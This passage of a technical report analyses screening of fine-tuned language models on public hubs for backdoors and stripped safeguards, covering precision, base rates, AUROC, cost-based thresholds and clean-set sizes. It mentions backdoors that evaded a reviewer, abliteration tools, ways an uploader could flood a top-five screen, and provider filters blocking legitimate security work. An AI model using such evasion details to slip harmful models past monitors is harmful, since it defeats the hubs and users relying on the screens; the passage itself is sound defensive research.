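$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

Bayes' rule converts the chance that a harmful model raises an alert, which researchers can measure in a test, into the chance that a model that raises an alert is harmful, which is what a reviewer wants to know.

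Suppose a hub screens 10,000 fine-tunes, 10 of them harmful, with Bulut's detection rate of 85.1% and false positive rate of 2.19%. Those rates come from one small model and one kind of backdoor, so the example illustrates the arithmetic and is not a forecast for a real hub. On average, the screener flags 8.5 of the 10 harmful models and 219 of the 9,990 benign ones. Of these roughly 227 alerts, 3.7% are correct, or about one in 27.

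The 8.5 is an average over many such batches. If the screener catches each harmful model independently of the others, it catches all ten in about 20% of batches and seven or fewer in about 18%.

An alert still raises the chance that a model is harmful from 0.1% to 3.7%, a 37-fold increase. The screener passes the other 9,773 models, and only about one in 6,600 of those is harmful, compared with one in 1,000 before screening.

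The next table keeps the error rates fixed and varies the number of harmful models.

| Harmful models in 10,000 | Prevalence | Hits | False alarms | Alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 851 | 197 | 1,048 | 81% |
| 100 | 1% | 85 | 217 | 302 | 28% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 8.5 | 219 | 227 | 3.7% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.9 | 219 | 220 | 0.4% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes, because nearly all the models are benign in every row but the first. The hub therefore can't tell from the number of alerts how many harmful models it has. It should expect 227 alerts with ten harmful models and 219 with none, but chance alone moves the count by up to 29 in either direction in 95% of batches, which is enough to hide the difference.

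### The base-rate fallacy

A false positive rate of 2% means that the screen flags 2% of harmless models. It is easily misread as meaning that 2% of the alerts are false. This mistake is an example of what psychologists call the base-rate fallacy, which is judging how likely something is from new evidence while ignoring how common it was to begin with.

Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applies the argument to programs that search a network's logs for signs of a break-in. Axelsson imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day, including ten from each of two break-ins, so the prevalence is 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that catches all 20 records and flags only one harmless record in 100,000 will raise about ten false alarms a day, a third of all its alarms. With a false positive rate of 2.19%, it would raise nearly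 22,000 false alarms a day. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits an intrusion detector more than the ability to recognise intrusions.

The same holds for fine-tunes, and the reason is clearest when we divide the hits by the false alarms:

$$\frac{\text{hits}}{\text{false alarms}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{d}{f}$$

The ratio of hits to false alarms is the ratio of harmful to harmless models multiplied by the ratio of the detection rate to the false positive rate. The first ratio depends only on what people upload, and the detector affects only the second, which is about 39 for Bulut's screen. With 10 harmful models in 10,000, the first ratio is 1/999, so there is about one hit for every 26 false alarms. For half the alerts to be real, the second ratio would have to be 999. At a detection rate of 85.1%, that means a false positive rate of 0.085%, or about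 nine false alarms in the whole batch.

A screener can improve the ratio by raising the detection rate or lowering the false positive rate. The detection rate can grow by a factor of 1.17 at most, because it can't exceed 100%, but the screener can in principle keep halving the false positive rate.

| Change to the screener | Hits | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 | 219 | 3.7% |
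| Detection rate raised to 100% | 10 | 219 | 4.4% |
| False positive rate halved | 8.5 | 109 | 7.2% |
| Both rates halved | 4.3 | 109 | 3.7% |

Precision doesn't measure everything a hub cares about. The screener in the last row has the same precision as the original but misses more than half of the harmful models. Perfect detection catches one or two more harmful models in each batch, which may matter a great deal, even though it barely improves precision.

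Bulut's output comparison did better on both rates. In the batch of 10,000, it would give 9.8 hits and 62 false alarms, a precision of 14%. However, the estimate of 62 comes from a single false alarm among 160 clean models, and its 95% interval runs from about 11 to 345 false alarms.

### How uncertain the number of false alarms is

The estimate for the weight page isn't much firmer, since it rests on seven flagged models out of 320. The 95% interval for that rate is about 1.1% to 4.4%, using the Wilson method, a standard formula for small counts. (Bulut's upper bound of 4.07% is lower because it is one-sided, which leaves a 5% chance that the rate is higher, rather than a 2.5% chance.) In the batch of 10,000, the low end of the interval gives 106 false alarms and a precision of 7.4%, and the high end gives 444 false alarms and a precision of 1.9%.

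The detection rate is also uncertain (interval 73% to 96%), but this affects precision much less. Across that interval, the expected number of hits ranges from 7.3 to 9.6 and precision ranges from 3.2% to 4.2%.

Before running the main experiment, Bulut defined success as a detection rate of at least 75% and an upper bound on the false positive rate below 5%. These are reasonable standards for the setting Bulut had in mind, a team that reviews updates from a supplier. At a false positive rate of 5%, a team that receives one update a week would get two or three false alarms a year. But a hub with a detection rate of 75% and the same false positive rate would get 7.5 hits and 500 false alarms from the batch, a precision of 1.5%.

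A test that produces no false alarms can still be consistent with an even higher false positive rate. Bulut repeated a small version of the experiment on Gemma 3 1B, a model about four times as large, and the reviewer flagged all 9 backdoored models and none of the 27 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false positive rate could be as high as 10.5%, which would mean 1,049 false alarms.

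These intervals also assume that the hub's benign models resemble those in the test. Bulut's 320 clean models all came from the same base model and were trained on the same kinds of coding task. A hub's false positive rate is an average over many kinds of fine-tune, so a small group with a high rate can raise it substantially. Suppose that 500 of the 9,990 benign models were trained to refuse more reliably, and that the detector mistakes 20% of them for attacks. Those 500 models would produce 100 false alarms, raising the total number of false alarms from 219 to 308.

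The detection rate also depends on which kinds of harmful model are in the batch. Bulut's reviewer never found the backdoor that changes one character of a host name. If all ten harmful models in the batch had that backdoor, the hub would probably get about 219 alerts, all of them false.

### Why AUROC hides the problem

Detector papers often report only an AUROC, which summarises the detection rate and the false positive rate over all thresholds. The detection rate is calculated only among harmful models and the false positive rate only among benign ones, so neither rate, nor the AUROC, depends on how rare harmful models are.

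The invented batch of 100 fine-tunes from the opening section had 10 harmful and 90 benign models, and the AUROC was about 0.94. The table below applies the same thresholds, with the same error rates, to 10 harmful models among 10,000.

| Flag at or above | Detection rate | False positive rate | Precision at 10% prevalence | Precision at 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 50% | 2.2% | 71% | 2.2% |
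| 50 | 80% | 10% | 47% | 0.8% |
| 30 | 100% | 30% | 27% | 0.3% |

The AUROC has a second weakness when harmful models are rare. To keep false alarms below 100 in the batch of 10,000, the screener needs a false positive rate of about 1% or less. Thresholds in that range can contribute at most 0.01 to the area under the curve. The rest of the area comes from thresholds that would produce too many alerts for the reviewers to handle.

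Two detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently in practice. Suppose the first gives nine of the ten harmful models higher scores than every benign model, and gives the tenth the lowest score of all. The second gives all ten harmful models higher scores than 90% of the benign models but lower scores than the other 10%. Both have an AUROC of 0.90. With the first detector, the screener can catch nine harmful models without a false alarm. With the second, the screener must flag 999 benign models before catching any harmful ones, and precision never exceeds 1%.

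The screener with the higher AUROC can be the worse one, as with the two auditing agents that Egler and colleagues compared. If the agents' detection rates at a 1% false positive rate held for the batch of 10,000, precision would be 2.3% for the agent with the higher AUROC and 5.3% for the other.

Averaging the two error rates also hides the difference in false alarms. Bulut compared the language-model reviewer with a scripted rule by balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracy on models that should be flagged and the accuracy on models that should not. The reviewer scored 92.8% and the rule 88.8%, a gap that was not statistically significant. But the rule raised nearly four times as many false alarms. In the batch of 10,000, the rule would raise 812 and the reviewer 219.

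### Precision-recall curves

A precision-recall curve plots precision, which the AUROC leaves out, against recall (the detection rate) at every possible threshold. A screener willing to examine, for example, ten alerts for each harmful model found can use the part of the curve where precision is at least 10% to see what share of harmful models would be caught.

For the first imaginary detector above, the curve stays at 100% precision until recall reaches 90%, then drops sharply. For the second, it never rises above 1%. The area under this curve, often reported as *average precision*, is about 0.90 for the first detector and 0.005 for the second. Random scoring gives an average precision roughly equal to the prevalence, here 0.1%, so a score that is poor in one test may be good in another where harmful models are rarer.

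Precision's dependence on prevalence is useful, but it also makes a published precision-recall curve easy to misread. A curve drawn from Bulut's test would pass through 85% precision, because 13% of the test models were backdoored. Before using such a curve, the screener has to recompute the precision at each threshold from the detection rate, the false positive rate and the prevalence expected on the hub.

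The recomputed curve is still limited by the number of clean models in the test. With 320 clean models, the lowest nonzero false positive rate the test can record is 1 in 320, or about 31 false alarms in the batch of 10,000. At stricter thresholds the test records no false alarms, so the curve shows 100% precision, which may be far from the true value. Measuring false positive rates below 1 in 320 takes many more clean models.

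### What is known about prevalence

Nobody has measured the prevalence of harmful fine-tunes on a public hub. The available figures count models whose makers advertise what they have done.

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* gives one such count, of 8,608 repositories in 2025. Hugging Face passed 2 million public models that year (Hugging Face, 2026), so the repositories made up roughly 0.4% of the total. But the count is a poor estimate of prevalence. The study searched names, tags and descriptions for terms that included "roleplay", "unlock" and "freed" as well as "uncensored", and some of these surely match harmless models. More than half of the repositories used GGUF, a file format for running models on home computers. People often publish GGUF copies of somebody else's model, so the count can include the same uncensored model many times.

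Prevalence estimates can become badly out of date within two years. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by the US broadcaster NPR, found more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face in May 2026 with refusals removed by abliteration, up from about 600 in 2024. The total number of models on the site grew much more slowly, so the share of abliterated models probably rose about fourfold, to around 0.2%. A tool called Heretic now automates abliteration with two lines of instructions and can finish in a few minutes.

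These shares understate the shares among language models because they are calculated from all the models on the site, including those for images, speech and robotics. Hugging Face's *hf derivatives monthly*, a table of the organisations whose models people build on most, lists 38,823 derivatives for Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, slightly more than the 38,818 for Meta. It lists another 5,162 for LeRobot, a robotics project. If only half the models on the site were language models, the shares among language models would be twice those above.

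These estimates are close to the 0.1% in the running example, but they describe openly labelled models. A hub needs the diff score mainly for models that are covertly or accidentally harmful.

No one has measured how common covertly harmful models are. A backdoored model with an innocent description doesn't appear in any keyword count. There might be one such model in 10,000 uploads, or far fewer. At one in 10,000, the example screen's precision is 0.4%, and halving its false alarms would still leave precision below 1%.

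Accidental harm could instead raise the prevalence. If a hub counts every model whose safeguards weakened during harmless training as harmful, several percent of its uploads might qualify. The precision would then be much higher, provided that the detector responds to this kind of change. So a hub needs to define "harmful" before it can interpret a prevalence figure.

### From daily uploads to daily false alarms

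The number of uploads is better documented than the number of harmful ones. Alibaba's Qwen models are the most common starting point for new models on Hugging Face. In a mid-August 2026 report, Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen. According to the passage that Constellation Research quotes, people added roughly 180 to 210 of them a day in the first seven months of the year.

If the hub screened all of these with a false positive rate of 2.19%, it would get about four or five false alarms a day, or 1,400 to 1,700 a year. The 95% interval on the rate widens the range to two to nine a day. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the hub would correctly flag a harmful fine-tune about once every six days, with about 26 false alarms for each one.

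One person might keep up with that, depending on how long each check takes. But a first pass over all 151,448 existing models would raise about 3,300 false alarms, as many as two years of new uploads would.

Other ways of counting give different totals. Fortune (2026) reported that Alibaba puts the number of Qwen derivatives at more than 300,000, about twice Hugging Face's figure for the same month. In the March report, Hugging Face counted 113,000, or more than 200,000 when it included every model tagged "Qwen". A hub has to decide which of these models it will screen before it estimates its workload.

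Qwen is also only a small part of the site. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese financial press article summarising the August report, puts the number of public model repositories at 2.43 million at the start of 2026 and 2.96 million at the end of July, a net increase of about 2,500 a day. If a hub could screen every new repository at the same false positive rate, it would get about 55 false alarms a day. This figure is too high for language models alone, since many of the new repositories hold other kinds of model. But the number of new models may grow faster as AI agents begin to upload them. In September 2026, software that identified itself as an agent created about one in seven new repositories of all kinds, including datasets and apps, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026).

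The number of alerts also depends on the kinds of file uploaded. Of the 134,553 Qwen derivatives in Hugging Face's table, 70% are adapters, 21% are listed as fine-tunes and 7% are quantized copies. If new uploads have the same mix, only about 40 a day are full fine-tunes, the kind on which Bulut measured the 2.19%. At that rate, they would produce about one false alarm a day. The weight page flagged no adapters in Bulut's test, so it might add few alerts for the 130 or so adapters uploaded each day. The reviewers would have a short queue, but only because the screen doesn't work on adapters, which make up most uploads.

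A more useful way for a hub to shorten the queue is to screen the most popular models first. In the August report's figures, 1.5% of the repositories account for 99.2% of all downloads, and 85.6% have fewer than 200 downloads in total. The top 1.5% is about 44,000 repositories, which would produce roughly 970 false alarms if the detector worked on all of them. But precision would change only if harmful models are more or less common among popular models than among the rest.

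## The cost of a false alarm and the cost of a missed harmful model

In the batch of 10,000 fine-tunes, the screener finds 8.5 of the 10 harmful models and raises 219 false alarms. Whether that is a good bargain depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If a false alarm costs $C_{\text{false}}$ and a missed harmful model costs $C_{\text{miss}}$, the expected cost is

$$\text{cost} = \text{false alarms} \times C_{\text{false}} + \text{misses} \times C_{\text{miss}}$$

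With the screen, the total cost is $219\,C_{\text{false}} + 1.5\,C_{\text{miss}}$. Without it, there are ten misses and no false alarms, so the total cost is $10\,C_{\text{miss}}$. The screen avoids 8.5 misses but adds 219 false alarms, so a flag is worth raising only if a miss costs more than about 26 times as much as a false alarm.

The required cost ratio of 26 is uncertain because the rates used to calculate it are uncertain. It ranges from 12 to 52 across the 95% interval for the false positive rate. It varies even more with prevalence: a miss would have to cost only 2.5 times as much as a false alarm if the batch contained 100 harmful models, but 257 times as much if it contained one.

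### The break-even probability

The same reasoning works for a single model. Suppose the model is harmful with probability $p$. Flagging it has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$, because the flag is a mistake only if the model is benign. Passing it has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$. Flagging is cheaper when $p\,C_{\text{miss}} > (1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$, which rearranges to

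$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived this rule for any choice between two classes. Only the ratio of the costs matters. If a miss costs 9 times as much as a false alarm, the screener should flag every model with more than a 10% chance of being harmful. If it costs 99 times as much, the threshold drops to 1%. So it can be right to flag a model that is probably benign, just as a bank can be right to decline a large card payment that is probably legitimate. In the running example, 3.7% of alerts are correct, which is the break-even probability when a miss costs 26 times as much as a false alarm.

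The screener has to measure both costs from the same baseline. Elkan found that a well-known dataset of German loan applicants fails to do this. Its cost table assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, although the bank ends up with the same amount of money either way. A fine-tuning service that refuses a model likewise loses its fee whether or not the model is harmful. If the service counts the lost fee as part of the cost of a false alarm, it must also subtract the fee from the cost of a miss.

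The rule also needs a probability that accounts for how rare harmful models are. Bulut's reviewer gave the model with the "Beech trial" backdoor a score of 93 out of 100. If 93% was the correct probability in Bulut's test, where 47 of 367 models had a backdoor, Elkan's formula for changing the prevalence lowers it to 8.3% for a batch with 10 harmful models in 10,000. The formula lowers a score of 50 to 0.7%. It assumes that the harmful and benign models on the hub resemble those in the test, and that the scores were accurate probabilities for the test.

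### How far to lower the threshold

Lowering the threshold adds hits and false alarms. If the detection rate rises by $\Delta d$ and the false positive rate by $\Delta f$, the screener avoids $\pi N \Delta d$ misses and adds $(1-\pi) N \Delta f$ false alarms. The change is worthwhile if

$$\frac{\Delta d}{\Delta f} > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \times \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{miss}}}$$

The left side is the slope of the curve that plots the detection rate against the false positive rate. The curve usually gets flatter as the threshold falls, and the best threshold is where its slope equals the value on the right. With 10 harmful models in 10,000, the first factor on the right is 999. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the screener should let the false positive rate rise by another percentage point only if that raises the detection rate by at least 10 points.

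The table applies this to the thresholds from the invented batch, with the same error rates but 10 harmful models among 10,000.

| Change | Extra hits | Extra false alarms | Worthwhile if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| From no screening to a threshold of 70 | 5 | 222 | 44 false alarms |
| From 70 to 50 | 3 | 777 | 259 false alarms |
| From 50 to 30 | 2 | 1,998 | 999 false alarms |

Totals can mislead when choosing a threshold. A threshold of 50 gives 8 hits and 999 false alarms, or about 125 false alarms per hit. If a miss were as bad as 150 false alarms, this would be better than not screening at all. But a threshold of 70 would be better still, because lowering it to 50 adds 259 false alarms for each of the three extra hits.

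The screen also stops being useful if misses are harmful enough that the hub should flag every model. In the running example, catching the last 1.5 harmful models would require flagging all the remaining models, which would add about 9,770 false alarms. That is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 6,600 times as bad as a false alarm.

Bulut's operating point therefore beats both flagging nothing and flagging everything as long as a miss costs between 26 and 6,600 times as much as a false alarm. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, recommend working out such ranges because people rarely know the costs exactly, and they change over time. A hub that doesn't know whether the ratio is 100 or 1,000 can still conclude that this screen is worth using.

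### When a flag leads to a second test

The cost of a false alarm depends on what happens to a flagged model. Suppose, using invented prices, that wrongly refusing a model costs $1,000 and a second test costs $10. Suppose also that the second test performs as well on flagged models as the auditing agent of Egler and colleagues did in its trials, catching 56.2% of harmful models with a false positive rate of 1%.

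If the service refuses every flagged model, it spends about $25,700 for each harmful model it stops. If it tests the flagged models first, it pays $2,270 for 227 tests, wrongly refuses about two benign models and stops 4.8 harmful ones. That comes to about $930 for each harmful model stopped.

The break-even probability falls as well. If the test has detection rate $d_2$ and false positive rate $f_2$, a model is worth testing when

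$$p\, d_2\, C_{\text{miss}} > C_{\text{test}} + (1-p)\, f_2\, C_{\text{refusal}}$$

If missing a harmful model costs $50,000, the service should refuse a model outright only if its chance of being harmful is above 2%. Because testing is cheap, the service should test any model whose chance is above 0.07%.

But the test also clears some harmful models that outright refusal would have stopped. The next table gives the total cost of each policy for the batch.

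| Policy | Wrongful refusals | Misses | Cost if a miss costs $10,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 0 | 10 | $100,000 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Refuse every flagged model | 219 | 1.5 | $233,000 | $293,000 | $367,000 |
| Test flagged models, refuse those that fail | 2 | 5.2 | $57,000 | $265,000 | $526,000 |

Testing is the cheapest policy if a miss costs less than about $57,000. Above that, this test misses too many harmful models, and the service would do better to refuse every flagged model or find a better test.

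*Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) gives airport security as an example of unequal costs, since missing a bomb is far worse than searching an innocent passenger. This is partly because a search takes only a few minutes. If an airport instead banned everyone who set off the metal detector, it would need a much less sensitive detector.

### What false alarms cost in practice

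The best-documented complaints about rejected fine-tunes are posts by affected users on OpenAI's developer forum. Outsiders can't check whether the users' training data was harmless.

In October 2025, the customer in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* ran a nearly controlled test by retraining on an old dataset with the same random seed and settings that had previously produced a passing model. The new model failed. OpenAI announced an update and said the customer might have to wait a day or two before retrying a rejected job.

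Some of these failures seem to have been crashes rather than judgements about a model. In a related thread, *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error*, customers posted messages showing that the check itself had hit an error. One asked for details of the fix and was told there was no further information to share. Another still had the problem after the update. Customers reported similar crashes in 2026, and in *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again*, one asked whether the finished model was usable. A crash leaves the customer without a confirmed working model, even though it is not a false positive in the statistical sense.

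Even a check that runs properly can give different results when repeated. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 checkpoints from two base models and two datasets, and found that safety scores varied, often substantially, with the random seed used in training and with random sampling of the model's replies. A model close to the pass mark can therefore fail by chance.

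Other customers were blocked before they had a finished model. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, one reported that OpenAI had rejected a training file for GPT-4.1 mini, although the same file worked with GPT-3.5 and OpenAI's public moderation model had flagged nothing in it, even at a threshold of 0.001. Another customer in the thread complained of spending time and money on a dataset only to have it blocked a month later. Microsoft doesn't charge for a job that fails because of harmful training data, but the customer still loses working time and faces a delay.

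A wrongful rejection does more harm when the customer can't try again, as could happen after a false alarm just before OpenAI stops accepting new fine-tuning jobs in January 2027.

False alarms can also hinder security work. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes using commercial AI models to investigate an attack on the company's systems. The investigators had to submit real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own machines. These false alarms were about prompts, not fine-tunes, but a screen for fine-tunes has the same weakness if it can't determine users' intentions.

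### What a missed model costs

Missing a harmful model does more damage in some cases than in others, so a single threshold for all models is a compromise. In Elkan's card-payment example, approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the whole amount, while refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 by annoying the customer. On these figures, the bank should decline a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above 15%, but a $10,000 payment if the chance is above 2%. Similarly, the harm from missing a harmful fine-tuned model depends on who could be hurt.

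A backdoor mostly harms the people who use the model and their customers, so the damage grows with the number of users. In its March 2026 report, Hugging Face found that the 200 most downloaded models on its site, 0.01% of the total, accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. By August, as the previous section noted, 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads. A backdoor in a top-200 model could therefore reach many more people than one in a typical repository, which would reach almost nobody. This is a good reason to use a lower threshold for popular models.

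Download counts are only a rough guide, though. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* calls them very noisy because any web request for a model's files counts as a download. A new upload also has no downloads. A hub could screen it again at a lower threshold once it becomes popular, but would have to do so quickly. Hugging Face reports that interest in a model tends to peak almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average.

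Popularity is also a poor guide to capability. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the August report, models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%. One small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. It converts text into numbers for uses such as search and cannot write a reply. A hub that looked only at downloads would give little attention to the largest models, which are often the most capable.

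A model without safeguards can do harm with a single user. The GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tune that Stanford HAI describes became more willing to help with bomb-making and malware, although the researchers had never trained it on those tasks. Somebody who wants such a model for private use has no reason to share it, so a download count near zero doesn't measure the danger. The harm from missing such a model depends on what it can do and what its owner wants to do with it.

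The harm from missing a harmful model also depends on what its owner could have used instead. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* cites a team that removed most of the safeguards from an open model with 70 billion parameters for under $200. Anyone can do this without a hub's permission, and thousands of uncensored models are already available, so one more of similar ability probably adds little harm. But if a company sells fine-tuning of a closed model more capable than any open one, a customer it refuses has no equal substitute. Weaker models can still contribute to harm. The same study mentions a team that wrote basic ransomware with an uncensored model, then improved it with a more capable model that had its safeguards in place.

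A missed harmful model does less damage if the company can withdraw it. A fine-tuning service that runs the model on its own servers can switch it off, which limits the damage to what happened before then. A hub can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. This is a particular problem for uncensored models, because people mostly run them on their own machines. The study found only one uncensored model among the 529 models available through OpenRouter, a service that offers access to many hosted models.

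### Catastrophic misuse and legitimate research

One missed model might help somebody carry out an attack that kills thousands of people. If the chance of such an attack is large enough, it outweighs the annoyance that false alarms cause customers, and the alert threshold should be very low. The right threshold is very sensitive to that chance.

Suppose that a catastrophe costs $10 billion and a wrongful refusal costs $1,000. If one missed model in a million leads to a catastrophe, a miss costs $10,000 on average, or ten times as much as a wrongful refusal. Refusing every flagged model is worthwhile only if this ratio is above 26, so in this case it would do more harm than good. If one missed model in 10,000 leads to a catastrophe, the ratio is 1,000 and the refusals are easily justified. If one in 1,000 does, the ratio is 10,000 and the service should close down, because it should refuse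 every fine-tune, flagged or not.

A service that takes catastrophic misuse seriously therefore has much stronger reasons to test models at a very low threshold than to refuse them at one. These reasons apply mainly to capable models. A backdoored model with 270 million parameters, like Bulut's, can redirect a web request but is unlikely to help anyone design a weapon.

Blocking legitimate work is also a harm, and some of that work requires flawed models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) deliberately misaligned eight open-weight models with thirteen datasets to find out how the resulting behaviour differs. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) misaligned GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to study defences. Bulut had to train backdoored models to measure whether anyone could detect them.

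An accurate screen would flag these research models, and the alerts would count as hits. The expected-cost formula would then treat each stopped experiment as a benefit, even though the researchers might have kept the model in a laboratory where it could hurt nobody. A service can correct for this by assigning such models a much lower cost of a miss. But an attacker can claim to be a researcher, so the service would need a way to verify users' identities.

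Most of the harm from false alarms and missed models remains unmeasured. Nobody has published how many harmless fine-tunes the services reject, or what customers lose as a result. Nor does anyone know how often a missed model leads to real harm, how severe that harm is, or how much research never starts because researchers expect a refusal. A service could estimate the harm from wrongful rejections by reviewing appeals and asking the affected customers. The harm from misses is harder to estimate, because victims of fraud or malware seldom learn which model the attacker used. Most of the harm from either error won't appear in a company's own accounts, because it falls on wrongly refused customers or on strangers.

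## Setting the threshold

A screener has to choose a threshold even if nobody can quantify how bad false alarms and misses are. Instead of weighing the two, the screener can fix the false positive rate, the number of alerts per day, or the share of alerts that may be false. These rules need different information, and some need far more clean reference models than researchers used in the published tests.

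### A fixed false positive rate

The screener computes the diff score of every model in a clean reference set and sets a threshold that only a tolerable share of those scores exceeds. With Bulut's 320 clean models and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the screener could flag every new fine-tune that scores above the third-highest clean score. A new benign fine-tune that resembles the clean models is equally likely to take any of the 321 places in the combined ranking. Its chance of ranking in the top three is 3/321, or 0.93%, which means about 93 false alarms in the batch of 10,000.

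That 0.93% is an average over all the clean sets the screener might have collected. A set with unusually low scores gives a threshold that is too low for every later batch. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) describes how much the true rate can vary. If the threshold is the $k$-th highest of $n$ clean scores, the true false positive rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $n+1-k$. For the third-highest of 320, 90% of clean sets give a true rate between 0.26% and 1.95%, or 26 to 195 false alarms in the batch. The spread shrinks slowly as the set grows. With 1,600 clean models and a target of 1%, about 3% of clean sets still give a true rate above 1.5%.

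A cautious screener can instead look for a threshold that keeps the rate below the target for, say, 95% of clean sets. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*, set out a procedure for this that Tong and colleagues devised. The screener goes down the sorted clean scores from the top. At the $k$-th highest, the probability that the true rate exceeds the target $\alpha$ is

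$$\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\binom{n}{i}\alpha^{i}(1-\alpha)^{n-i}$$

The threshold is the lowest score that keeps the probability of exceeding the target false positive rate at or below 5%. With 320 clean models and a target of 1%, that probability is 4% at the highest clean score and 17% at the second-highest, so the screener may flag only fine-tunes that score above every clean model. The average false positive rate is then 0.31%, well under the target, but this threshold will probably miss more harmful models than one with a 1% rate would.

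The clean models used to set the threshold must be different from those used to build the score. Bulut's script learns which words are normal from 22 clean fine-tunes, so those models would look less suspicious than new clean ones. Bates and colleagues split their clean data in two, using one half to build the score and the other to set the threshold.

### How many clean models a low rate requires

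When none of $n$ clean models raises an alarm, the highest plausible false positive rate is about $3/n$. At that rate, $f$, the chance of seeing no alarm is $(1-f)^n$, or about 5%. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The same limit applies if the screener sets the threshold just above the highest clean score.

| Clean models, none flagged | Highest plausible false positive rate | False alarms in the batch of 10,000 at that rate |
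|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 5,266 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 581 |
| 320 | 0.93% | 93 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 30 |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | 10 |

Supporting a claim that the false positive rate is below 0.1% therefore requires testing about 3,000 clean models if none of them raises an alarm, about 4,700 if one does, and about 6,300 if two do. Even a rate of 0.1% means ten false alarms in the batch, as many as there are harmful models.

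*Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) gives the formula for the smallest usable clean set, $\log\delta / \log(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the target false-alarm rate and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of exceeding it. A 1% target with a 5% chance of exceeding it requires at least 299 clean models. A screener with fewer has to accept a higher rate or less confidence. For example, a screener who has 50 clean models and flags only models that score higher than all 50 can be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 5.8%, or 39% confident that it is below 1%.

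### A fixed number of alerts per day

A hub that can examine only five models a day might flag the five with the highest scores. This needs no clean reference set and guarantees that the reviewers can keep up.

If the hub receives 200 fine-tunes a day, the batch of 10,000 arrives over 50 days and produces 250 alerts. Only ten models in the batch are harmful, so at least 240 of those alerts are false. A better detector could catch more of the ten, but precision could not exceed 4%.

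Flagging the top five also makes the threshold depend on what else arrived that day. Five alerts cover 5% of uploads on a day with 100 and 1.25% on a day with 400, so the same harmful model might be flagged on a quiet day but pass on a busy one. An attacker could exploit this by uploading a few odd but harmless models that score higher than the harmful one. If somebody uploads 40 copies of a backdoored model in one day, at least 35 of them pass.

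A threshold based on past scores avoids most of this. The hub finds the score that 2.5% of the last few months' uploads exceeded and uses it as a fixed threshold, which gives five alerts a day on average. If uploads are independent, ten or more alerts arrive on about 3% of days, so the reviewers need some slack or a queue. The advantage is that a sudden jump in alerts becomes informative.

### The cost rule

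When the relative harm of misses and false alarms is known, the screener should lower the threshold as long as the extra hits are worth the extra false alarms, as derived in the previous section. Measuring the extra hits is hard in practice because it requires labelled harmful models as well as clean ones.

If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, as in the earlier example, each extra percentage point of false positives has to raise detection by about ten points. In Bulut's test, one clean model is 0.31 points of the false positive rate, and one backdoored model is 2.1 points of the detection rate. A lower threshold that flagged one more clean model would therefore have to raise detection by about 3.1 points, which means catching at least two more backdoored models. The decision to lower the threshold would then depend on a single model out of 47, whose backdoor might be unlike any on the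 hub.

Researchers who choose a threshold without saying how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm often assume a ratio anyway. When benign and poisoned scores don't overlap, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues put the threshold a quarter of the way from the highest benign score to the lowest poisoned one. When the scores do overlap, they choose the threshold that gives the largest difference between the detection rate and the false positive rate, known as Youden's J. This gives a one-point rise in the detection rate the same weight as a one-point fall in the false positive rate. At a prevalence of 0.1%, equal weighting is right only if a miss is as bad as 999 false alarms. Some services might accept that ratio, but they should choose it deliberately.

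A screener with few harmful examples can roughly compare the harm from missed models with the harm from false alarms, to decide whether the tolerable false positive rate is nearer 2% or 0.1%. The screener can then choose the threshold that gives that rate on the clean reference set.

### A cap on the share of false alarms

Reviewers may care more about what share of their alerts are worth reading than about the false positive rate. A screener can limit the share that aren't by requiring, for example, that on average no more than half of the flagged models are benign. Statisticians call the average share of false flags the *false discovery rate*.

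The method starts by turning each diff score into a *conformal p-value*, which compares a new fine-tune with the $n$ clean ones:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of clean scores at least as high}}{n + 1}$$

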